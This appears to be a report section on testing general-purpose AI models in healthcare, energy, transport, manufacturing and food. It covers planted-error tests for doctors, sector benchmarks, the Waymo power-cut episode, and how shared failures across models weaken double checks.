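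Other experiments compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which correct AI advice made 223 health professionals about ten times as likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. Sánchez reports that wrong suggestions also sharply reduced the accuracy of doctors reading breast scans, and that doctors trained in AI were still misled in another trial.

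Seeing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily help doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who read the reasoning behind a misleading answer often kept their original diagnosis or changed to a worse one. The estimated effect is very imprecise, so only its direction is informative.

Whether a model helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Let *b* be the doctors' accuracy without the model, *r* their accuracy when its advice is right, *w* their accuracy when it is wrong, and *e* the share of wrong advice. Their overall accuracy with the model is (1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*, which is better than *b* when:

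*e < (r − b) / (r − w)*

If doctors are right 75% of the time alone, 85% with right advice from a model and 50% with wrong advice, the model improves their accuracy as long as it is wrong less than 29% of the time. If right advice raises their accuracy to only 78%, the limit falls to 11%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a hospital should apply it separately to mistakes that could kill.

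Half the recommendations in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. Doctors who have seen a tool be right for weeks may check its answers less carefully than doctors in a short experiment, so such trials could overestimate how many errors people catch.

### Whether doctors lose skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy in Poland. Sánchez reports that after doctors began using AI routinely, the rate at which they found precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The software was built only to spot growths on video. Because the study compared periods before and after the AI was introduced, other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall.

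A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, the share hardly changed, at 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after. Each doctor typically used the AI for only 100 to 300 examinations, which may be too few for skills to fade.

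Neither study shows what happens to a doctor who relies on a general-purpose model for years. Such a model can take over more of the work, including choosing what to ask and writing down the reasoning, so the effect could be larger. The effect could also be the opposite, since Penda's officers started to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study.

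### A test protocol for a hospital

A hospital can combine these methods to test a particular product. Before testing the letter-writing tool, the hospital should write down which results it would accept.

The first step is to test the tool alone on local cases. The hospital could draw 300 recent discharges at random, then add 200 difficult ones, such as patients whose medicines changed on their last day. For each case, three clinicians list what the letter must include and what it must leave out, and flag the items that could cause severe harm. Without such a list, a reviewer can easily miss an omission. Software can grade the letters against the lists once doctors have checked a sample of its grading. If none of the 300 random letters contains a dangerous error, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors is about 1%.

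Evaluators can then plant errors in the drafts to measure how well doctors check them. This test should run in a copy of the records system, so that no altered letter can reach a patient. Suppose 20 doctors each review 100 drafts, and one draft in ten contains a planted error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. If they catch 160 of the 200 errors, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. If one draft in 100 contains a dangerous error in normal use and doctors miss 20% of these, one signed letter in 500 would still contain one, or 400 letters a year out of 200,000.

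That number means little until the hospital compares it with current care, because doctors also make mistakes in letters they write themselves. The hospital should randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool, as Agweyu and colleagues did, because a doctor who alternates between the two may carry habits over. Reviewers then check the signed letters for errors without knowing which group they came from. They would need about 2,300 letters from each group to tell a 2% rate of dangerous errors from a 1% rate. Reading all of them would take around 385 hours at five minutes a letter. Reviewers would need more letters if those by the same doctor tend to contain similar mistakes.

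A before-and-after comparison would cost less but could be badly misleading. In ALLIANCE, the doctors' accuracy rose by half after they used the AI tool, but the control group improved just as much with ordinary searches. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that outcomes such as deaths matter most, but many other things affect them. Errors in signed letters are a reasonable compromise as the main measure, as long as the hospital doesn't present fewer errors as proof of healthier patients.

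The hospital also needs **results for each patient group**, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 5% of patients need an interpreter, and 8% of their letters contain a dangerous error, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. The overall rate is just under 1%, but patients who need an interpreter face about 13 times the risk of other patients. The hospital should choose the groups in advance, for example by age, sex, language and disability, and test extra cases from the small ones. Published trials may include too few patients from some groups. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan analysis were over 55, so that trial provides little evidence about the older people who occupy many hospital beds.

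If the tool passes, the hospital should rerun the local cases whenever the model or its instructions change, and repeat the planted-error test a few months later, once doctors are used to the tool. It could also ask each doctor to write a few letters a month without the tool and track the letters' quality, to detect any loss of skill before an outage forces doctors to work unaided.

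## Test results from energy, transport, manufacturing and food

A grid company can check some of a model's answers with a simulator, which calculates whether a proposed switching step would overload a line. This is easier than checking a model's advice in a hospital, which takes several doctors, who may disagree. Carmakers and factories can also test a good deal in software, but simulation is much less help with a farmer's question about a diseased crop.

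### Energy: what models know and what they can calculate

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members are mostly power companies, tests models on questions across 35 fields that 94 specialists wrote and reviewed. According to EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025), models scored 83% to 86% on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when they had to write short answers, and the top models scored 46% to 71% on the expert-level questions.

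The size of the drop depended on the model. In EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), GPT-5's score fell from 88% to 67% and Grok 4's from 88% to 52%, with web search available both times. Lucky guesses explain little of the drop. If each question had four options and a model guessed whenever it didn't know, a score of 88% would mean that it knew 84% of the answers. The drop probably has more to do with the right answer being easier to recognise than to produce, and a control-room engineer who asks the model a question doesn't give it four options.

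These models are now old. EPRI adds newer ones to a public benchmark, and the next phase will be pilots in which power companies use assistants in their normal work (EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*). Until those pilots produce results, the scores are mainly useful for ruling models out.

Calculating how a grid will behave is harder than answering questions about grids. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 questions without tools. Some questions asked which parts of a network would exceed their limits, while others contained a false assumption or left out necessary information. The models averaged 39%, though several were small. GPT-5.4 did best with 73.5%, but it scored only 62.5% on checking limits, a task close to what a switching adviser has to do.

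The models also often failed to identify questions they couldn't answer. On the questions that tested this, they answered 78% of the answerable ones correctly but handled only 41% of the unanswerable ones properly. A control-room assistant will often get unanswerable questions, since a sensor may have failed or a crew may not have reported what it did.

Chowdhury and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 verified information about which parts of each network were connected. Its score on connection questions rose from 28 out of 40 to 39 out of 40. Most grid companies could easily do the same, provided their own network data are correct. With only 40 questions, the true error rate could still be about 11%.

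In another experiment, GPT-5.4 had to choose where to connect small generators to a local network. It found the best locations in 20% of cases alone and in 70% when a simulator gave it feedback on up to ten proposals over five rounds. The procedure kept the best acceptable option that the simulator had evaluated, so a bad proposal wasted time but couldn't become the final answer. A simple rule of thumb with the same simulator found the best locations in 55% of cases. The rule took a fraction of a second, compared with more than seven minutes for GPT-5.4, but its choices were on average much further from the best.

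### Energy: what a simulator can miss

Grid engineers look for pairs of lines or transformers whose simultaneous loss would overload the rest of the network. There are usually too many pairs to study each in detail. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a small test grid with 1,035 possible pairs and let them simulate 80. The models had to report the 20 most dangerous pairs.

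GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A conventional method that starts with the most heavily loaded equipment found 52%, and picking pairs at random found 8%. GPT-5.5 had simulated every pair it reported, so an engineer checking its report line by line would have found nothing wrong, even though the report left out about 14 of the 20 worst pairs.

Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that a dangerous situation is secure. A simulator can't prevent this if the model never runs it on the dangerous case. It is sensible to run the conventional ranking first and then use the model to suggest additions. The test covered only eight variants of one grid, with a simplified calculation that ignored voltage, and GPT-5.5's results varied widely between variants. The test is therefore better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they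 would happen on a real grid.

The same model did almost perfectly on smaller problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) set 41 kinds of engineering task and used a program to recompute each answer, ignoring the model's explanation. An agent running GPT-5.5 averaged 0.97 on the published tasks and nearly 1.00 on new ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Most of the power networks had only a few nodes, and the agent received all the data it needed and didn't have to decide which of a thousand cases deserved attention.

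Cheaper models, which a company might choose to save money or to run them in-house, scored between 0.44 and 0.93. One of them, GLM-4.6, scored 0.78 with one piece of agent software and 0.44 with another. Some mistakes were serious, including a fault current a thousand times too small. Engineers use the fault current to choose equipment that can safely interrupt a fault.

Trashchenkov also found a mistake in the checking program. Three agents had correctly identified the same faulty section of a line, but the program marked them wrong. The benchmark's reference solution contained the same mistake because it used the same code. An operator that relies on a simulator should therefore check some of its results by hand or with independently written software.

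Grid staff also spend a lot of time searching records. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, created two years of artificial data for 761 devices, with about 25,000 inspection reports, fault reports and other documents. Models could search these and run calculations for up to five minutes per question. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest overall, at 74.2%. It answered 85% to 89% of questions about single devices correctly, but only 48.7% of those that compared several devices. The next-best model scored 13.3% on the comparisons.

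Models often found the relevant records but still answered incorrectly. Another model, Kimi K3, retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence needed for the comparisons but got only 2.7% of the answers completely right. A maintenance planner who asks a model which transformer is in the worst condition is asking for this kind of comparison. It would be safer to have the model examine each transformer separately and use ordinary software to rank the results.

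These results don't apply to neural networks trained only on grid calculations. Mylonas and colleagues mention two examples, DeepOPF and CANOS, which quickly approximate the cheapest safe way to run power stations. Such a network does only one kind of calculation, so engineers can compare thousands of its answers with those of a conventional solver. A language model could use one as a tool, but a good score for the tool would not show that the language model had given it the right problem to solve.

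### Energy: assistants in use

The California grid operator's Genie consists of several smaller tools that inform staff but don't act. One searches outage requests for keywords, another finds similar past outages, and another drafts nightly summaries. Latitude Media reported that operators were testing four of the tools separately as of July 2025. This makes errors easier to trace, but the tools may still fail when used together.

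The pilot's first measure of success was how long it takes to review an outage, and the grid operator had not yet established how long that took without Genie. Using time as the only measure is dangerous because reviews also get faster when staff stop checking. The pilot should also count the conflicts between outages that reviewers miss, with and without Genie.

NLR's control-room assistant, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. According to NLR, its intended uses include outage studies with 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, or one every 1.8 seconds. Nobody could read the results at that speed, so engineers would depend on the assistant to select which ones to show them.

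American power companies sometimes switch off lines in dangerous weather to prevent wildfires, and operators must then decide whether disconnecting further lines would relieve the rest of the network. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a general-purpose model trained on the answers of an optimisation program to propose which lines to disconnect. Grid software can check each proposal. An operator considering such a model should compare it with the optimisation program, which may already be fast enough.

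*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit are limiting wider use of AI at power companies. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without that record, an engineer investigating a bad recommendation can't tell whether the model misread the right procedure or never found it.

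Nuclear plants have so far given generative AI limited authority. Diablo Canyon in California installed a tool called Neutron Enterprise to help staff navigate technical documents (The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (2025)). According to eWeek, the plant's owner, PG&E, estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for records and procedures, and described the tool as a "copilot", not a "decision-maker".

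Neutron isn't a good test of general-purpose models, because its developer, Atomic Canyon, trained its own FERMI models to handle nuclear documents. The company told Utility Dive that its earlier attempts with more general language models had failed on the technical vocabulary. It also claims that FERMI is 40% more accurate than existing products, which is hard to interpret without those products' error rates. If they found the right document 60% of the time, FERMI could find it 84% of the time (40% more often) or 76% of the time (40% fewer errors).

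The US nuclear regulator's staff use SimplifAI, a tool that runs on a general-purpose OpenAI model and answers from the agency's own documents, according to FedScoop. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (2025) want to use language models to interpret the technical specifications that plants must follow, as part of deciding whether a change needs the regulator's approval. This is riskier than finding a document, which an engineer can easily check by reading it. A wrong answer that no approval is needed may mean that nobody outside the plant looks at the change.

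EPRI Journal advises power companies to start with tasks where errors are easy to detect and do little harm, such as drafting and summarising. This advice fits the test results, but the two conditions don't always go together. Leaving one valve out of a summary is a small, ordinary error, but it is very hard to detect, and a maintenance crew may rely on the summary.

### Transport: models that help to drive

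Driving models have far more authority than these assistants, because a car must often act before anyone could approve its decision. In 2024, researchers at Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, presented a driving model built on Gemini. It takes camera images and a simple instruction, such as "turn left", and produces the path the car should follow.

In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared a driving model's planned paths with those that human drivers had taken in recorded scenes. Planning improved by 6.7% when the model first wrote out its reasoning. However, the recording continues unchanged whatever the model decides, so a slight steering error never takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, where the next error might be larger. The researchers acknowledged this weakness. Their model also processed only a few images at a time and didn't use radar or laser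 sensors.

Waymo's taxis combine several components rather than simply running on this research model. In December 2025, the company described a system in which a component trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle, while another reacts quickly to sensor data and a separate layer checks the planned path. The taxi drives itself, but the component derived from Gemini is only one part of the system that controls it. Waymo's safety record is therefore evidence about the whole system, and another company couldn't expect the same record from putting Gemini in a car.

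Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) also writes a short explanation before choosing a path. Nvidia tested it in a simulator where the scene responds to the car, so that errors could build up. In difficult scenes, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths. In a test car, it responded in 99 milliseconds, the time a car travelling at 50 km/h takes to move 1.4 metres. Some language models in the voice-control experiment by Feakins and colleagues took many seconds to respond.

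Further training made Alpamayo's explanations 37% more consistent with its driving, so the explanations must sometimes have failed to match the driving before. An investigator should therefore not treat the explanation as a reliable account of why the car moved. The 12% figure is also an improvement over another model, so a transport operator can't use it to work out how many kilometres the car would drive between dangerous errors. Nvidia presents Alpamayo mainly as a teacher model that carmakers can use to train smaller ones. A carmaker that does so has to test the smaller model separately.

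Planning tools usually only provide information. Abdulhak and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot, CHATATC, from more than 80,000 records of American programmes that hold flights on the ground when an airport is too busy. It could give the rate and length of a particular programme and the reason for it, but had trouble with questions involving superlatives, such as which programme was the longest. This resembles the difficulty with comparing devices in PowerBench, and the remedy is similar, because a database can sort records by length without a language model.

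Microsoft's OptiGuide (2023) uses a language model to turn a logistics planner's questions, such as what would happen if a supplier closed, into code for a conventional optimisation program. GPT-4 got about 93% of the test questions right. The program's arithmetic is dependable, but if the code misstates what the planner asked, the program will give a precise answer to the wrong question. Showing the planner a plain description of what the program calculated would let the planner catch some of these errors.

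### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

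A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes even though staff are working as fast as usual. These numbers are invented, but the same would happen in any service where a model needs human approval and one event affects every user.

This is evidence that human approval can work as a safeguard on an ordinary day but fail in an emergency, when many cases need approval at once. A hospital whose staff approve a model's prescriptions, or a distributor whose clerks approve a model's orders, could have the same problem.

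Waymo attributed the episode to the confirmation requests and didn't blame the component trained with Gemini. A car with entirely conventional software and the same rule about asking for help would also have had to wait, so the episode is not evidence that general-purpose models drive badly. It also doesn't show how a general-purpose model would behave if its own data centre lost power, because a driverless car carries the computers it needs to drive.

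Waymo responded by sending its cars information about large power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. In the terms used for other models, the cars move from acting after approval to acting alone for some decisions. This should shorten the queues, but it also removes a check during an emergency, when pedestrians and other drivers may behave unusually. Waymo can simulate many junctions under those conditions, but it would also have to include the remote staff in the simulation to find out whether they could keep up.

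### Manufacturing: code and robots

The controller code that Siemens's Industrial Copilot drafts for engineers can fail in several ways. It may not compile, so the controller can't run it. It may run but do the wrong job, or do the right job but break a safety rule, such as "the press must not close while the guard is open".

Whether a program compiles is easy to test, but compiling is weak evidence that it is safe. If 90% of a model's programs compile and 70% of those obey every safety rule, only 63% of all its programs are usable, yet a supplier could truthfully advertise the 90% figure.

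*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with conventional tools to write code for industrial controllers. A compiler reports mistakes in the code. A model checker, a program that explores every state the controller could reach, then looks for any state that breaks a stated rule. The language model uses both reports to revise the code. The share of successful attempts rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

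Newer models write much better code than those in the study, so 72% is a poor guide to current products. The method is still valuable. If a model checker finds no violation of a rule, the program obeys that rule in every state of the simplified machine that the engineers described, which no number of ordinary trials could establish. But the checker only tests the rules it is given, so it won't flag a press that closes during a power dip if nobody thought to forbid that. The description of the machine may also leave out a worn brake or a slow sensor.

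A factory should therefore report three figures separately for any code-writing model: how often its code compiles, how often the code passes the safety checks, and how often it works on the real machine without changes. The last figure is the most expensive to obtain, and engineers need it to judge how carefully to read the model's next draft.

Developers build general-purpose robot models by taking a model that processes images and language and training it further to produce movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in 2025, is one example. These models are meant to let a robot attempt a new task from a spoken or written instruction, whereas a conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed.

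*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models in more than 600 head-to-head tests on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and settings, ran two models on the same task without knowing which was which, and judged which did better. Letting evaluators choose the tasks makes it hard to tune a model to the test, and the rankings were more accurate than those from conventional evaluations. A ranking is of limited use to a factory, though, because the top-ranked model may still drop too many parts.

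A factory deployment gives a better idea of the reliability required. Figure, which makes humanoid robots and develops a general-purpose model for them, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It aimed for them to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. Even at 99%, the robots would have misplaced 900 of the 90,000 parts, and somebody might have had to stop the line for each one.

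The job was also highly repetitive, so the result is weak evidence of what makes these models different. A harder test would introduce an unfamiliar part or move the fixture, and would count failures and the times the robot came too close to a person. Simulation can help with the robot's path, but it is less reliable for friction, flexible materials and people acting unexpectedly.

### Food: advice, safety and orders

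Chatbots are well suited to giving farm advice because many small farmers rarely see an agricultural adviser. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh et al., 2024) describes a chatbot that the development organisation Digital Green had deployed in four countries, where it had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers. The chatbot draws on a library of agricultural documents and only provides information, but a farmer with no other adviser may follow its advice without checking it.

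These figures show that farmers found the service worth using, but not whether harvests improved. Models also do well on agricultural exams. *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* (Silva et al., 2023) reports a score of 93% on questions for certified crop advisers. As in medicine, models may do much worse in practice, because a farmer may send a blurred photograph or not mention last week's rain.

A farm service could find out more by giving randomly chosen villages access to the model first and comparing their harvests, spending and pesticide use with those of villages that get access later. The trial would have to run for at least a growing season, and the provider may replace the model before it ends. Researchers could put the farmers' saved questions to the new version, but this wouldn't show whether the farmers would have followed its advice.

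In August 2023, a user of the meal planner from the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave listed cleaning products as ingredients. The planner, which ran on an OpenAI model, suggested a drink that would produce chlorine gas. The user was testing the tool's limits, and no sensible person would have made the drink. A list of permitted ingredients would have prevented the suggestion, and testers would have had to enter items other than food to find the problem.

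The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most American food, introduced a language-model assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Staff can use it to summarise reports of harm, compare product labels and identify priorities for inspection. The following month, CNN reported that some employees had seen it invent studies. Staff can catch an invented study by looking it up, but it is harder for them to notice that Elsa has wrongly left a factory off the inspection list, because nobody visits the factory.

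Recalls are better suited to testing. Food companies already run practice recalls, in which staff pick a batch and trace where it came from and which customers received it. A company could give a model the records from 100 past or practice recalls and count how many affected deliveries the model missed. The company should report false alarms separately, because they waste food, while a missed delivery can make people ill. It could then let the model search emails and scanned delivery notes while ordinary software traces the batch numbers.

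Old orders are also easy to reuse as tests. Before letting Choco's Autopilot process orders unreviewed, a distributor could run several thousand old orders through the software and compare the results with what customers finally accepted. It should count dangerous errors separately from expensive ones, because replacing a hospital's nut-free dessert with an ordinary one could kill a patient, while sending ten boxes of tomatoes instead of one is a nuisance.

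### Where simulation can check a model

The four sectors differ in how much of a model's work software can check before anyone acts on it.

| Sector | What software can check | What it may miss | Test an operator should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Overloads and voltages after a proposed step | Dangerous cases the model didn't propose, and out-of-date network data | Control-room exercise with planted errors |
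| Transport | The car's response to recorded and invented scenes | Events nobody invented, and delays among remote staff | City-wide emergency exercise that includes the staff |
| Manufacturing | Whether code compiles and obeys written safety rules | Missing rules, worn parts and unexpected human behaviour | Long runs on the real machine, with changed parts and conditions |
| Food | Past orders and practice recalls | Whether advice suits a particular field or farmer | Randomised trial over a growing season |

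Simulation is most useful when the model proposes a specific action whose effects engineers can calculate. It is much worse at catching omissions. Suppose the switching adviser makes 5,000 recommendations a year and one in 100 would overload a line. A simulator that catches 98% of those 50 dangerous recommendations misses one. If the adviser also fails to mention a serious danger in one case in 500, it makes ten such omissions a year, and checking its recommendations in the simulator may catch none of them. Engineers who had seen the simulator catch so many bad recommendations might well trust the adviser too much.

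The grid company could measure this in its control-room training simulators. Suppose 20 engineers each handle 30 simulated faults, half with the adviser and half without. In 30 of the 300 cases with the adviser, the testers make it recommend an unsafe step, and in another 30 they make it leave out a danger. The test should include both kinds of error because engineers may catch most of the unsafe steps but few of the omissions. Some exercises should include a flood of alarms, and some should take place at the end of a night shift. The company would then know how often its engineers catch the adviser's mistakes in realistic conditions.

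## Measuring how failures are shared

A hospital can measure how often its doctors miss errors by planting some in the drafts its letter-writing tool produces. That rate doesn't show whether other hospitals using the same model are sending out letters with the same wrong dose, or whether a second model would have caught the mistake. Answering those questions requires measuring how far failures are shared across hospitals and models.

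If a model misreads the abbreviation for a new drug, it will probably do so at every hospital that uses the model, as soon as the drug comes into use. Doctors who write their own letters also make mistakes, but mostly different ones at different times, so someone may notice the first few and warn the others.

### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, decisions can get worse even if nothing unexpected happens. The usual worry about this "algorithmic monoculture" is that an unexpected event will cause them all to fail.

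In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The algorithm helps whichever firm goes first. If both use it, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, which is subject to the same errors as the first. The second firm's own ranking would have been less accurate, but independent of the first firm's. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be good enough that each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

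This proof depends on competition for something scarce. Food distributors looking for new suppliers during a shortage face such competition, but hospitals summarising their own patients' records don't. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates the most that a similar market could lose when firms follow advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

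Shared failures affect essential services more directly when they weaken double checks. If a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 2% of wrong doses, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same wrong dose once in 2,500 cases. If both then rely entirely on the same model, which misses 1%, each will miss half as many wrong doses as before, but together they will miss one in 100, which is 25 times as many.

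### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Giving the doctor and the pharmacist different models may not prevent shared errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

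Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that their answers are independent.

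Random picking is a weak baseline because exam writers include wrong answers meant to be tempting. Some of the agreement probably comes from how the questions are written and would also appear among people.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were unsuitable. Hires were weakest when all the employers used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They were strongest when employers used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike, so greater accuracy can outweigh a loss of diversity.

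Later studies found that taking a vote among many models helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a popular wrong answer often won the vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases. The correction that shrank the number of independent tasks in the NOHARM study also applies to votes:

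*effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)*

For nine models, that gives about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would give only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the models would probably do better on clear-cut questions. But a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent opinions would be.

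The correlation between pairs of models doesn't fully describe the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, as Trashchenkov's faulty checking program did with three agents. An operator should therefore examine by hand every case that all its models get wrong.

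Computer programs allow a stricter test because their output is either right or wrong. In a 1986 experiment, 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Out of a million random inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 programs tested to fail, compared with an expected 115 if failures had been independent. Many agents had used the same incorrect shortcut in a geometry calculation, even when they came from different companies and wrote in different programming languages.

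Taking the majority output of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single program that failed 10,469 times accounted for more than half of the original average, so voting mainly protected against one very bad program.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will fail more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinct failure patterns in programming, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with exam questions. An operator should measure how often models fail together on its own task.

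### How often two checks fail together

Reliability engineers estimate common-cause failure with a number called the beta factor. Suppose two checks each fail with probability *Q*, and a share β of those failures has a cause that defeats both checks at once. The remaining failures are independent. Then:

*chance that both fail = (1 − β)²Q² + βQ*

The first part covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures from a shared cause. If each check fails once in 100 cases and β is 0, both checks fail once in 10,000 cases. If β is 0.3, the first part is 0.000049 and the second is 0.003, so both checks fail about once in 330 cases. The shared cause accounts for 98% of these double failures. Even a β of 0.05 raises the rate to about one in 1,700.

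The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found should not be used as β. In the two invented pairs of models below, each model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 6 | 18 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| β | 0 | About 0.24 |

Pair A's models fail together no more often than they would by chance, while Pair B's do so three times as often. The agreement rate is the same for both pairs because it leaves out every question that only one model got wrong. It also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. If one model reads a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg and the other reads it as 500 mg, both are wrong, but comparing their answers would at least raise an alarm.

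A published correlation between errors is a better rough guide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula in which *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates and ρ is their correlation:

*chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

When both error rates are equal and small, ρ has almost the same effect as β. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and, with one way of reading the models' internal activity, found an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. At those correlations, two checks that each fail once in 100 cases would both fail about once in 270 cases within a family and once in 370 between families. Choosing the second model from another family therefore helps a little, but double failures would still be far more common than the one in 10,000 expected if the checks failed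 independently.

In their own data, the benefit of using different model families was smaller still. Both models accepted 9.8% of false statements in pairs from the same family, and 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models, the figure was slightly higher for pairs from different families. These error rates were also much higher than an operator would accept in a safety check, and rare errors may be more or less correlated than common ones.

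The operator can estimate β by running both checks on the same cases. When failures are rare, β is close to the share of one check's failures that also occur in the other. If each check fails on 30 of 3,000 cases and nine of those failures coincide, the estimate is about 0.3, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5. Adding difficult cases would produce more failures to compare, but the result would then describe difficult cases rather than ordinary work.

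Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a partial check for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The operator gives both models a statement and its opposite, such as "line 12 is live" and "line 12 is dead". If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. A low count of these errors doesn't show that the models rarely fail together, because both can consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

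Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied a version of the beta factor to three models that read official web pages about chemical hazards. They saw too few failures to measure the fraction that was shared, so they tried every value from zero to one. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs, the second made seven in 87 and the weakest made 30 in 90. A majority vote failed once in 90 runs, when a call to one model was lost and the other two disagreed. The vote protected against the weaker models' mistakes but did no better than the best model alone.

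All three models share the program that combines their answers. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a 5% failure rate in this program would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the second-best model. An operator should test this program too, including what it does when one model doesn't reply.

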